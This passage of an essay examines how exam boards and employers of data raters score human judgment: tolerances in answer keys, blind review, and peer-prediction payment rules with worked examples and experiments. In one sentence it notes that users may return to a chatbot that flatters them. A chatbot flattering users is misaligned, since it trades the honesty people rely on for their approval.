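Even senior examiners sometimes seem to defer to the principal examiner. When Morin and colleagues brought examiners together to discuss difficult answers, senior biology examiners readily explained why their marks differed from the principal examiner's, but senior English examiners were often reluctant to admit to a different mark unless it was close. Keeping quiet in a meeting isn't the same as entering a false mark, and nobody's pay depended on the discussion. Still, the deference was greatest in the subject where the mark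 scheme left the most to judgment.

A principal examiner with unusual taste can still be useful. If every examiner applies the same taste, two students who write similar essays will get similar marks, and neither gains from a lenient marker. But students whose essays are good in a way the principal examiner doesn't value will get low marks, because no other examiner will mark them higher. Employers of raters face the same tradeoff when they impose one reading of an ambiguous rule.

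### Accepting more than one answer

The simplest change to an answer key is to accept every answer a careful person could defend. Rhead and colleagues cite international studies of questions marked out of six, in which examiners gave the same mark 46% to 75% of the time and were within one mark of each other 87% to 98% of the time. A tolerance of one mark would therefore stop exam boards from treating most of these differences as failures.

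Accepting marks within one of the key would also make the check easier to pass without reading the answers. Someone who picks a mark from zero to six at random has a one in seven chance of matching the key exactly, but a three in seven chance of coming within one mark of it for most seeds. Including seeds that deserve zero or full marks would at least catch a marker who gives every answer a three.

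Exam papers of the same length can need different marking tolerances. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) estimated how far students' total marks would fall from the definitive mark on two 60-mark papers. A tolerance of one mark would cover 95% of students on the first paper but only 59% on the second, where the tolerance would have to be three marks to cover 94%.

Tolerances can also protect a decision after it has been made. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* describes a review in which the original mark stands if the second mark is within, say, three marks of it. This keeps a reviewer from replacing one defensible mark with another.

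If a gold question has two possible answers and accepts both, every rater passes it. An employer collecting preferences can instead add a few comparisons with an obvious answer and score raters only on those, since even very subjective tasks have clear cases. Some payment rules use no answer key. Recording the range of views properly is expensive, however. Röttger and colleagues say it takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, and mention one study that used 641 raters for only 15 items.

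### Hiding the first answer from the reviewer

Seeing the first answer may influence a reviewer's own. Morin and colleagues had examiners mark some scripts from clean copies and review others with the original marks and notes visible. The reviewers usually kept the original mark, and their marks varied less than those of examiners who worked from clean copies. This was partly because reviewers had been told to change a mark only if it was an error.

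Letting an auditor see the rater's answer can inflate the audit score. Suppose a rater and an auditor are each right on 90% of two-answer tasks and make independent mistakes. If the auditor doesn't see the rater's answer, they agree 82% of the time. If the auditor sees it and accepts it without thought on half the tasks, they agree 91% of the time, even though the rater's labels are no more accurate.

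Switching to blind review, however, increases the reward for guessing the auditor's answer, because raters have little reason to guess when the auditor tends to accept whatever they entered. The switch also lowers scores, so an employer who makes it should lower the pass mark at the same time.

The way a disagreement is settled can also affect raters' incentives. Some exam boards send a sample of long answers to two examiners who don't see each other's marks. Rhead and colleagues describe one board that may take the higher mark if the two are close enough, and another that always pairs an examiner with a senior one and uses the senior's mark. Only the second method gives an examiner a particular person to imitate.

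A second opinion costs about as much as the first and may add little. In one part of *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE*, a study by QCA, a former regulator, pairs of examiners double-marked annotated scripts. Compared with single marking, consistency improved by 0.6% of a mark in English and not at all in business studies. Making existing audits blind is cheaper for an employer of raters than having two people do every task. The auditor needs more time per task because there is no answer to start from, but the employer doesn't need additional opinions from auditors.

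Schools ask for reviews of marks they already doubt, so these reviews are a poor guide to how common marking errors are. Tes' *How many exam grades include marking errors?* reports that reviewers found an error in 38.8% of the 513,045 exam components they looked at after the summer 2025 exams. At GCSE, schools requested reviews for only 2.7% of entries, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*.

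### Sending disputes to outsiders

When a rater and an auditor disagree, the employer could ask people who work with neither of them to judge the case. Exam research offers little evidence on how well this works, because exam boards settle such disagreements internally. In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, for example, the principal examiner settled any case where two marks differed by more than 10% of the range. This produces a final mark but can't reveal a problem with the principal examiner's own standard. Moderators at Cognizant likewise appealed to the people whose judgements they were disputing, or to the client.

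Better evidence comes from AI benchmarks of factual questions, where outside specialists found many faulty answers that the original reviewers had approved. For questions about a policy, the people who wrote it are the natural panel, since an outsider can say only how the text reads. A panel asked about a preference only adds more opinions.

Suppose an employer audits 1,000 decisions a week and finds 80 disagreements. Sending each to a panel of three takes 240 extra judgements. If the panel backs the rater in 30 of the 80, the raters' average score rises from 92% to 95%, and the employer learns that the auditor was wrong at least 3% of the time. The panel should see the two answers without knowing whose they are. It should also receive some decisions on which the rater and auditor agreed, because errors they share never lead to a dispute. Sending 100 of these would take another 300 judgements,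 more than the disputes take.

### Asking raters for their reasons

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested whether raters do better when they have to justify their answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether 700 web pages were relevant to searches such as "dogs for adoption". Some also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their answer. The researchers compared the workers' judgments with relevance labels from TREC, a long-running series of search engine evaluations.

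A single worker was right 65% of the time without giving a reason and 80% of the time with one. Combining five workers' answers raised accuracy to 86% without reasons and 92% with them. The researchers hadn't yet used the quotations for anything, so the gain came from asking for them. People may read more carefully when they need a quotation, or careless workers may have avoided the longer task.

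Giving reasons added little time for practised workers. Those who had done at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with reasons and 27 without. But only 8% of workers did that many, and beginners took much longer to learn to work quickly when they had to find quotations. The researchers paid five cents per task either way, so beginners weren't paid for the extra time.

Reasons also make a review more useful. In another version, reviewers saw the first worker's answer and quotation, then confirmed or changed the answer and explained why. Accuracy was 85% with one reviewer and 96% with four. McDonnell and colleagues report that review corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. These reviewers saw the first answer but didn't simply accept it, as many of the exam reviewers seem to have done. An employer who can't hide the first answer could at least require reviewers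 to defend their decisions in writing and let them change any answer they disagree with.

The answer key should also include a reason for each label. In a pilot study, the workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the TREC labels the team was using as its key. The labels came without explanations, and the researcher studied them closely but never worked out why they differed, so the team switched to another set. If the original judges had written a one-sentence reason for each label, the team might have found out whether the judges were mistaken or were applying a different idea of relevance.

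Asking raters for reasons is a better way to check whether they were careful than whether they gave their honest judgment. A rater who expects the auditor to call a borderline page irrelevant can usually find a quotation to support that answer. For content policy work, it may help to make raters cite the rule they applied. If an auditor has overlooked the exception for quoted slurs, the auditor will then see raters who lost points citing it repeatedly.

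### Checking against outcomes

The surest way to stop raters from guessing the auditor's answer is to score them against a result that can be checked, so that predicting the answer key means predicting the truth. For example, an employer can run two programs to check a rater's claim about which one sorts a list correctly, or wait for a football match to check a rater's prediction of the score.

Such checks can also be wrong. A program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be faulty, and automatic graders sometimes reject correct answers, as one did with many physics solutions. Luck also affects whether a prediction turns out to be right. A rater who correctly judges that a team has a 70% chance of winning, and therefore predicts a win, will still be wrong three times in ten.

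Some outcomes are known only for cases that somebody has already noticed. A biopsy can show whether a rater was right to label a patch on a scan as cancer. But doctors take biopsies mainly from patients whose scans look suspicious, so if the rater and the doctor both miss a tumour, their mistake may go undetected for years.

For many tasks, such as judging whether a post broke a platform's rules or whether a reply was warm enough, no later event will prove the rater right. An employer could record whether users came back the next day, but they may also come back to a chatbot that flatters them.

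Exam boards could avoid most disagreements over marks by asking only questions a computer can mark. In the data Rhead and colleagues analysed in 2016, computers had marked 54.5 million answers with no discrepancy between the first and final marks. English exams still include essays because, as Morin and colleagues explain, examiners generally consider long written answers the best test of higher-order skills. An employer who drops every task without a checkable answer will get more reliable labels, but those labels may no longer cover what the employer wanted to know.

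## Scoring raters without an answer key

An employer who has no checkable answers can use peer prediction, a family of payment rules that compare a rater's report with other raters' reports instead of an answer key. Peer prediction requires no gold items, and there is no auditor whose opinions a rater could study. But raters now have a reason to guess each other's answers. Under the simplest of these rules, they are in the same position as entrants in Keynes's beauty contest, who try to pick what the other entrants will pick.

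### Paying raters to match each other

Output agreement rewards two raters when they give the same answer to the same task. In the ESP game, a well-known example, two people see the same picture, type words that describe it and score points when both type the same word. The game has collected labels for more than 100 million pictures. A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the partner may not know the species.

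*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) proves that the rule draws out the raters' common knowledge, not what each knows privately. Something is common knowledge if all the raters know it, all know that the others know it, and so on without end. For any question, there is an equilibrium in which both raters give the best answer their common knowledge supports, meaning that neither can gain by changing their own answers while the other keeps theirs. Reporting everything they know is often not an equilibrium.

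Two raters can even settle on an answer that both know is wrong. Waggoner and Chen give an example, recast here as content moderation. Suppose 40% of posts are harmless, 35% contain a threat that only an expert would notice, and 25% contain a threat that a novice would notice too. The expert recognises every threat but can't tell which ones the novice would miss.

If the novice answers honestly, an expert who sees a threat should expect the novice to have missed it 58% of the time (35 out of 60), so the expert does better by answering "harmless". The novice, expecting the expert always to answer "harmless", does best to give the same answer even when the threat is obvious. Both then call every post harmless, although 60% of posts contain threats and both raters noticed the threat in 25% of all posts.

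Unlike an auditor's fixed answer, the answer that each rater has to match here changes with every step of reasoning.

Output agreement is especially likely to discourage honest reports of rare answers. On two-answer tasks, it makes honesty an equilibrium only if raters can expect others to have seen the same answer they did, whichever answer that is. Suppose 2% of posts break a rule, and raters catch 80% of these but also wrongly flag 3% of the rest. A rater who believes a post breaks a rule should expect another rater to flag it only about 30% of the time, and will match more often by not flagging it.

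Common answers can disappear too, if raters have impressions that vary by degree but can only answer yes or no. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses output agreement in this setting, which resembles much real labelling. For example, a moderator sees posts that range from mild to vicious and has to remove each one or leave it up.

Suppose impressions of severity follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, two raters' impressions have a correlation of 0.8, and the policy is to remove everything above 1. A rater whose impression is exactly 1 should expect the other rater's to be about 0.8, which means the other would probably leave the post up. The rater therefore gains by removing only posts above 1.25, which is 1 divided by 0.8. If the other rater does the same, the best cutoff rises to 1.56, and then to 1.95. The share of posts removed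 falls from 16% to 11%, 6% and 2.5%, and approaches zero as the raters keep adjusting to each other.

Marks on a scale drift in a similar way. In the earlier example, a rater thought a reply deserved a 2, the usual mark was 5, and the best report to an honest auditor was 3.5. If a fellow rater who also moves halfway towards 5 replaces the auditor, the best report becomes 4.25. Repeating the reasoning raises it to about 4.6 and eventually to 5. Waggoner and Chen prove that when raters estimate an average and lose points in proportion to the square of the difference between their reports, this reasoning always ends at the common-knowledge estimate. That estimate is good enough when raters have a lot of common knowledge about the item, but when they have almost none, the employer learns only the usual mark.

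No other rule can guarantee more than this for every group of raters unless the employer can verify answers. Waggoner and Chen's proof pairs an expert with a rater who knows nothing. The uninformed rater's answers don't vary with the truth, so the answer that pays the expert best on one task pays best on every task. Any rule that guarantees more without verification therefore has to assume something about what raters know.

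### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a rule, the Bayesian truth serum, that can reward an unpopular answer. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

log(share of people who gave it / share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted earn a positive score, and answers that turn out less common earn a negative one. A second part of the score rewards good predictions. For each possible answer, it multiplies the actual share by log(own prediction / actual share), and adds up the results. A perfect prediction earns zero and any other prediction loses points.

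The rule relies on people treating their own taste as evidence about everyone else's. In the earlier example, raters choose between a short, warm reply and practical advice for a person whose dog has died. A rater who prefers practical advice knows that at least one person does, and will probably predict a larger share of raters choosing it than a rater who prefers the warm reply would. Raters on each side therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate how many people share their answer.

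Suppose raters who prefer the warm reply predict that 75% of people will choose it, and raters who prefer practical advice predict 55%. If each rater treats their own prediction as certain and knows what the other side predicts, they expect these scores (using natural logarithms):

| | Score for choosing the warm reply | Score for choosing practical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by raters who prefer the warm reply | +0.08 | −0.15 |
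| Expected by raters who prefer practical advice | −0.17 | +0.32 |

Under the truth serum, everyone expects to do best by answering honestly. Under output agreement, raters who prefer practical advice would expect to match 45% of the time by saying so and 55% of the time by conforming. Like Ewerhart and Schmitz's two-number contract, the truth serum keeps raters' own answers separate from their guesses about other people.

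Prelec's guarantee requires a very large number of people answering the same question, but employers often collect only three or five labels per task. Witkowski and Parkes later designed a version for yes-or-no questions that needs only three people. As Gao and colleagues explain, it takes a second rater's prediction, raises it if the first rater answered "yes" or lowers it if they answered "no", then scores the result by how well it predicts a third rater's answer. But Dasgupta and Ghosh point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) that raters can earn the highest possible score under this version by all giving the same answer. Both versions also require raters to make a prediction on every task, which takes time.

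### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

The same weakness affected the original peer prediction method, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005. It uses a rater's answer to forecast another rater's answer and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. To calculate the forecast, the employer must know how raters' impressions are related. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is everyone giving one fixed answer. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that the honest equilibrium typically isn't the highest-paying one.

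Dasgupta and Ghosh wanted a rule under which careful, honest work would pay best. Theirs applies to two-answer tasks and asks for no predictions. A rater's score on a task is

score = (1 for a match with another rater, otherwise 0) − (chance agreement)

The employer estimates chance agreement from other tasks, using a different set for each rater. If one rater answers "A" on a fraction f of their set and the other on a fraction g of theirs, chance agreement is fg + (1 − f)(1 − g).

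Raters who always say "A" match every time, but f and g are both 1, so chance agreement is also 1 and they earn 0. Raters who flip coins also earn 0 on average. Suppose "A" is correct on half of the tasks, and two honest raters are each right 95% of the time. They match on 90.5% of tasks and would match on 50% by chance, so each earns 0.905 − 0.5 = 0.405 per task.

More generally, if "A" is correct on a share h of the tasks and each rater is right with probability p, the expected score is

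2(2p − 1)² × h(1 − h)

The score shrinks when one answer is much more common than the other. If only 2% of posts break a rule, two raters who are each 95% accurate earn an average of about 0.03 points per task. To give them the same incentive to read the posts, the employer has to pay about 13 times as much per point as it would if both answers were equally common.

Subtracting chance agreement solves the earlier problem with rare violations. The rater who saw a violation expected only a 30% chance that the other rater would flag it, so flagging it lowers the expected matches on that task by 0.4. But flagging it also raises the rater's overall flagging rate, which lowers the deductions on other tasks by 0.9. The honest answer has the higher expected score because 30%, though less than half, is far above the 4.5% of posts that raters usually flag.

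The deduction can add a lot of random variation to the scores. If the employer estimates chance agreement from a single other task, an honest rater in the balanced example loses a point on about one task in 20. Over 100 tasks, this rater expects 40.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Using many other tasks for the estimate reduces the standard deviation to about 2.9. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, treat such variation as a matter of fairness. They compared how much scores varied under different rules by simulating the rules on three million peer assessments by students on the online course platform edX.

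### Picking the longer reply

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and pays everyone more than any other equilibrium. The proof assumes that raters who make no effort can only give answers unconnected to the task, such as random guesses. Real raters can also base their answers on a cue they all see at a glance.

Suppose raters compare two chatbot replies, "A" is whichever reply appears on the left, and the longer reply is on the left half of the time. Raters who all pick the longer reply then match on every task, but chance agreement is only 50%:

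| What all the raters do | How often they match | Chance agreement | Score per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Read carefully and answer honestly | 90.5% | 50% | 0.405 |
| Pick the longer reply | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The rule scores agreement about length the same as agreement about quality. Honest raters would have to be right every time to match the score of raters who read nothing.

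Raters do best by doing what they expect the others to do, as in Keynes's contest, so either honest rating or picking the longer reply can persist once everyone does it. Assume, as before, that the longer reply is better on 80% of tasks. If everyone else picks the longer reply, an honest rater matches them 77% of the time and earns 0.27, instead of the 0.5 from picking the longer reply too. If everyone else is honest, a rater who picks the longer reply also earns 0.27, instead of the 0.405 from being honest.

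Gao and colleagues, who modelled students grading each other's essays, prove that this problem affects every rule that uses only raters' reports and doesn't require the employer to know in advance how raters' impressions are related. No such rule can guarantee that raters do best by working honestly. If answers based on a glance follow the same statistical pattern as answers based on careful reading, raters earn the same for both, even though careful reading takes more effort.

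### Adding trusted checks

An employer can rule out the shortcut by sometimes comparing raters' answers with those of a trusted person who doesn't use it. For unchecked tasks, the employer can pay a fixed amount, as in the grading system that Gao and colleagues ran for three years, or use peer prediction so that every answer affects the rater's pay. Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction can increase the number of trusted checks needed, although they expected people to think it would reduce that number.

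Suppose careful reading takes 15 cents' worth of a rater's time, and a point is worth $10 to the rater, perhaps because it helps them keep the job. Suppose also that the trusted person is always right. On a checked task, reading raises the chance of matching the trusted person's answer from 80% to 95%, which is worth $1.50. If unchecked tasks pay a fixed amount, reading is worthwhile as long as the employer checks more than one task in ten, whatever the other raters do.

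If the employer instead scores unchecked tasks with the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, an honest rater gives up 0.23 points, or $2.30, on each one when the other raters pick the longer reply. The employer then has to check about 64% of tasks before a rater gains by being the only one who reads the replies. Checking 45% would make honest work pay more than the shortcut if everybody switched together, but raters already using the shortcut would have no reason to switch alone.

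Gao and colleagues show that fixed pay never needs more checks than the combination, provided the shortcut is an equilibrium that would pay everyone more than honesty even if reading took no effort. Under fairly natural assumptions, every general-purpose rule they examined meets this condition. They also assume that rewards cost the employer nothing, which is more realistic for students' marks than for wages.

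Peer prediction does better if raters start out honest. In the same example, a rater who switches to the shortcut while everyone else reads loses 0.135 points, or $1.35, per task, much more than the 15 cents the shortcut saves. The employer could then manage without trusted checks, but it would have to be confident that raters wouldn't settle on a shortcut together. Fixed pay with checks works whatever raters expect of one another.

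According to Gao and colleagues, De Alfaro and colleagues extended the effect of a few checks by arranging students in layers. Trusted graders check only the top layer, and peer prediction rewards the layers below. The checks give the top layer a reason to grade honestly, which gives the next layer a reason to do the same, and so on down. Honest grading is then the only equilibrium, provided the top layer's incentive is strong enough and every student knows which layer they are in. Facebook's layered audits had a similar structure, though the people at the top may have made the same mistakes as those below.

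### When paying for agreement raises accuracy

Despite these problems, paying for agreement can make labels more accurate when the main problem is that raters don't try. Unlike a flat wage, output agreement gives them a financial reason to read carefully, as long as the other raters are reading. On tasks with two possible answers, someone who flips a coin will match a 95% accurate rater 50% of the time, while a second rater with the same 95% accuracy will match 90.5% of the time.

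The employer can also compare every answer with another rater's. If careful reading takes $1.25 of a rater's time, a match has to be worth about $3.10 to justify it. With a perfect answer key that covers one task in ten, a match with the key has to be worth about $28. Comparing raters requires at least two labels for each task, but many employers collect several anyway.

The incentive weakens as more raters become careless. If half of the others flip coins, a match has to be worth about $6.20 for the incentive to hold. The incentive can also disappear if the task offers an easy cue. But when raters are strangers who can't communicate and the task offers no obvious shortcut, the correct answer may be the easiest one to agree on.

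Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested different incentives on online workers and found that asking workers to consider their peers' answers improved accuracy. One of the financial incentives came with a description of the Bayesian truth serum. Even workers who don't follow the mathematics may look at the task more carefully when they think about what a careful colleague would answer.

*Enhancing reliability using peer consistency evaluation in human computation* (Huang and Fu, 2013) compared scoring workers against gold answers with scoring them against other workers, and found that peer scoring could produce even better results. Workers also did significantly better when the researchers didn't evaluate them but told them that their answers would become the standard for evaluating future workers. This would be cheap for an employer to try, and raters would have nobody else's answers to guess.

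Peer prediction has also worked outside labelling. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared it, on an online polling platform, with prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of future events. Peer prediction performed about as well, and it can handle questions whose answers nobody will verify.

### An experiment with Halloween sweets

Those results leave open what raters do when honesty takes no effort and they have time to find a strategy that pays better. *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 1,988 people played 861 games. In each round, all the players in a game visited one imaginary house, and each secretly received one sweet, either M&M's or gummy bears. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and players didn't know which type they were visiting. They then told a clown which sweet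 they had received, and the clown paid them according to everyone's claims.

Players got a dollar for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average earnings per round. Before playing, they had to pass a quiz on the rules, and the instructions made clear that they could claim either sweet. They couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Most groups played 20 rounds.

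Gao, Mao and colleagues tried four payment rules. Honesty was an equilibrium under all of them, but so was some way of coordinating that ignored the sweets:

| What the rule pays for | Bonus if all are honest | Bonus if all coordinate | Games that ended in coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching another player, with most for "M&M's" | $0.91 | $1.50 | about 46% |
| Matching another player, with equal pay for both sweets | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% |
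| Certain mixed claims, such as a three-to-one split | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | under 5% |
| Certain mixed claims, with little for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% |

Under the rule that paid most for "M&M's", a third of players reported M&M's in every round, and another third switched to doing so during the game. When both sweets paid equally, players tended to settle on reporting gummy bears, which they were slightly more likely to receive (55%). Some said in the exit survey that they chose gummy bears because they expected others to have them.

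The two rules in the lower half of the table made coordination difficult or unprofitable, but they didn't make people honest. No game under either rule ended with everyone telling the truth, compared with at most about 5% of games under the other two rules. Under the rule that rewarded a three-to-one split, more than half of the players claimed sweets almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what would pay.

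Another group earned a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when answering honestly takes no more effort than answering strategically. The payment rule may prompt people to look for a strategy they would not otherwise have considered.

The comparison with flat pay isn't perfect, because the players on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Players paid by peer prediction stayed in one small group and could see which answer it was settling on, which raters on a large platform usually can't. Most importantly, looking at a sweet takes no effort, so the experiment doesn't test whether paying for agreement makes careless raters read. It is good evidence that people will coordinate when they earn more by doing so and can see how.

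The truth serum has had some success with questions people might prefer not to answer honestly. In a 2012 study by John and colleagues, which Gao, Mao and colleagues describe, psychologists answered an anonymous survey about questionable research practices. Those in the truth serum group admitted to more of them than the control group did. Researchers have proposed more than 25 rules for rewarding truthful answers without verification. But the evidence that these rules work on real people is limited and generally weak, and most are hard to explain to the people whose pay depends on them.

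### Asking the same rater twice

Employers can also compare a rater's choices with that rater's own earlier choices. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for people who choose between chatbot replies. These raters can disagree with an expert, and with one another, without anyone being wrong. In "self-consistency monitoring", the employer slips some pairs of replies into a rater's work twice and counts how often the two choices match.

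In their model, a rater reads a share η of the tasks carefully and flips a coin on the rest. An expert's check then produces a match with probability

(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how clearly both the rater and the expert tend to favour the same reply. If 70% of careful people would choose one reply in each pair, and the expert's choices vary in the same way, c is only 0.16. A rater who reads everything matches the expert 58% of the time, and one who reads 80% of the tasks matches 56.4% of the time. Distinguishing them with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 10,000 checks.

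When the rater does the same task twice, the two choices match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ) / 2

where δ allows for careful people sometimes changing their minds. If δ is 0.1, the fully careful rater is consistent 95% of the time and the one who reads 80% of the tasks is consistent 86% of the time. The employer needs only about 110 repeated tasks to tell them apart.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compared expert checks with repeated tasks on four real sets of preference data. On the three sets with many close calls, even an ideal test, given the exact split of opinion, would have needed 100 to 500 expert checks per rater to bring errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth set had clearer preferences and needed far fewer. Repeated tasks did better over a wide range of sample sizes, particularly when most choices were close. The researchers point out that a company that could afford hundreds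 of expert checks per rater each week could hire the experts to do the labelling, and would then need a way to check the experts.

They also compared ways of paying for consistency. The earlier work on golden questions by Liu, Cai and colleagues used a bonus for passing a test. With that bonus, the company's shortfall from the ideal outcome was only about 4.5 times smaller with 100 checks than with ten. If pay instead rises steadily with the rater's average consistency, the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of checks, so it would be about ten times smaller. No other contract in their model can improve on that rate. Paying this way also avoids a pass mark that a good rater could miss by one answer.

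Raters gain nothing from guessing anyone else's opinion when the employer only checks whether they answer a repeated question the same way. Someone who chooses practical advice both times scores as well as someone who chooses the warm reply both times. This check suits preference data, where the employer wants each rater's own view. It is much less useful for content moderation, because a moderator who misreads a rule the same way every time will look consistent.

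In the model, the careless rater flips coins, but a real one may prefer a simple habit. Someone who always picks the longer reply is consistent 100% of the time, while the careful rater is consistent 95% of the time because they sometimes change their mind about close calls. A bonus for consistency could therefore encourage the same shortcut that defeats the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule. Swapping the order of the replies the second time would expose a rater who always clicks on the left, but the employer would still need suitable gold items to catch one who goes by length.

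Raters may also recognise a repeated pair and copy their first choice from memory. Leaving several days between the two appearances and choosing pairs that don't stand out would make this harder. But a longer gap also gives honest raters more time to change their minds, which the employer shouldn't count as carelessness.
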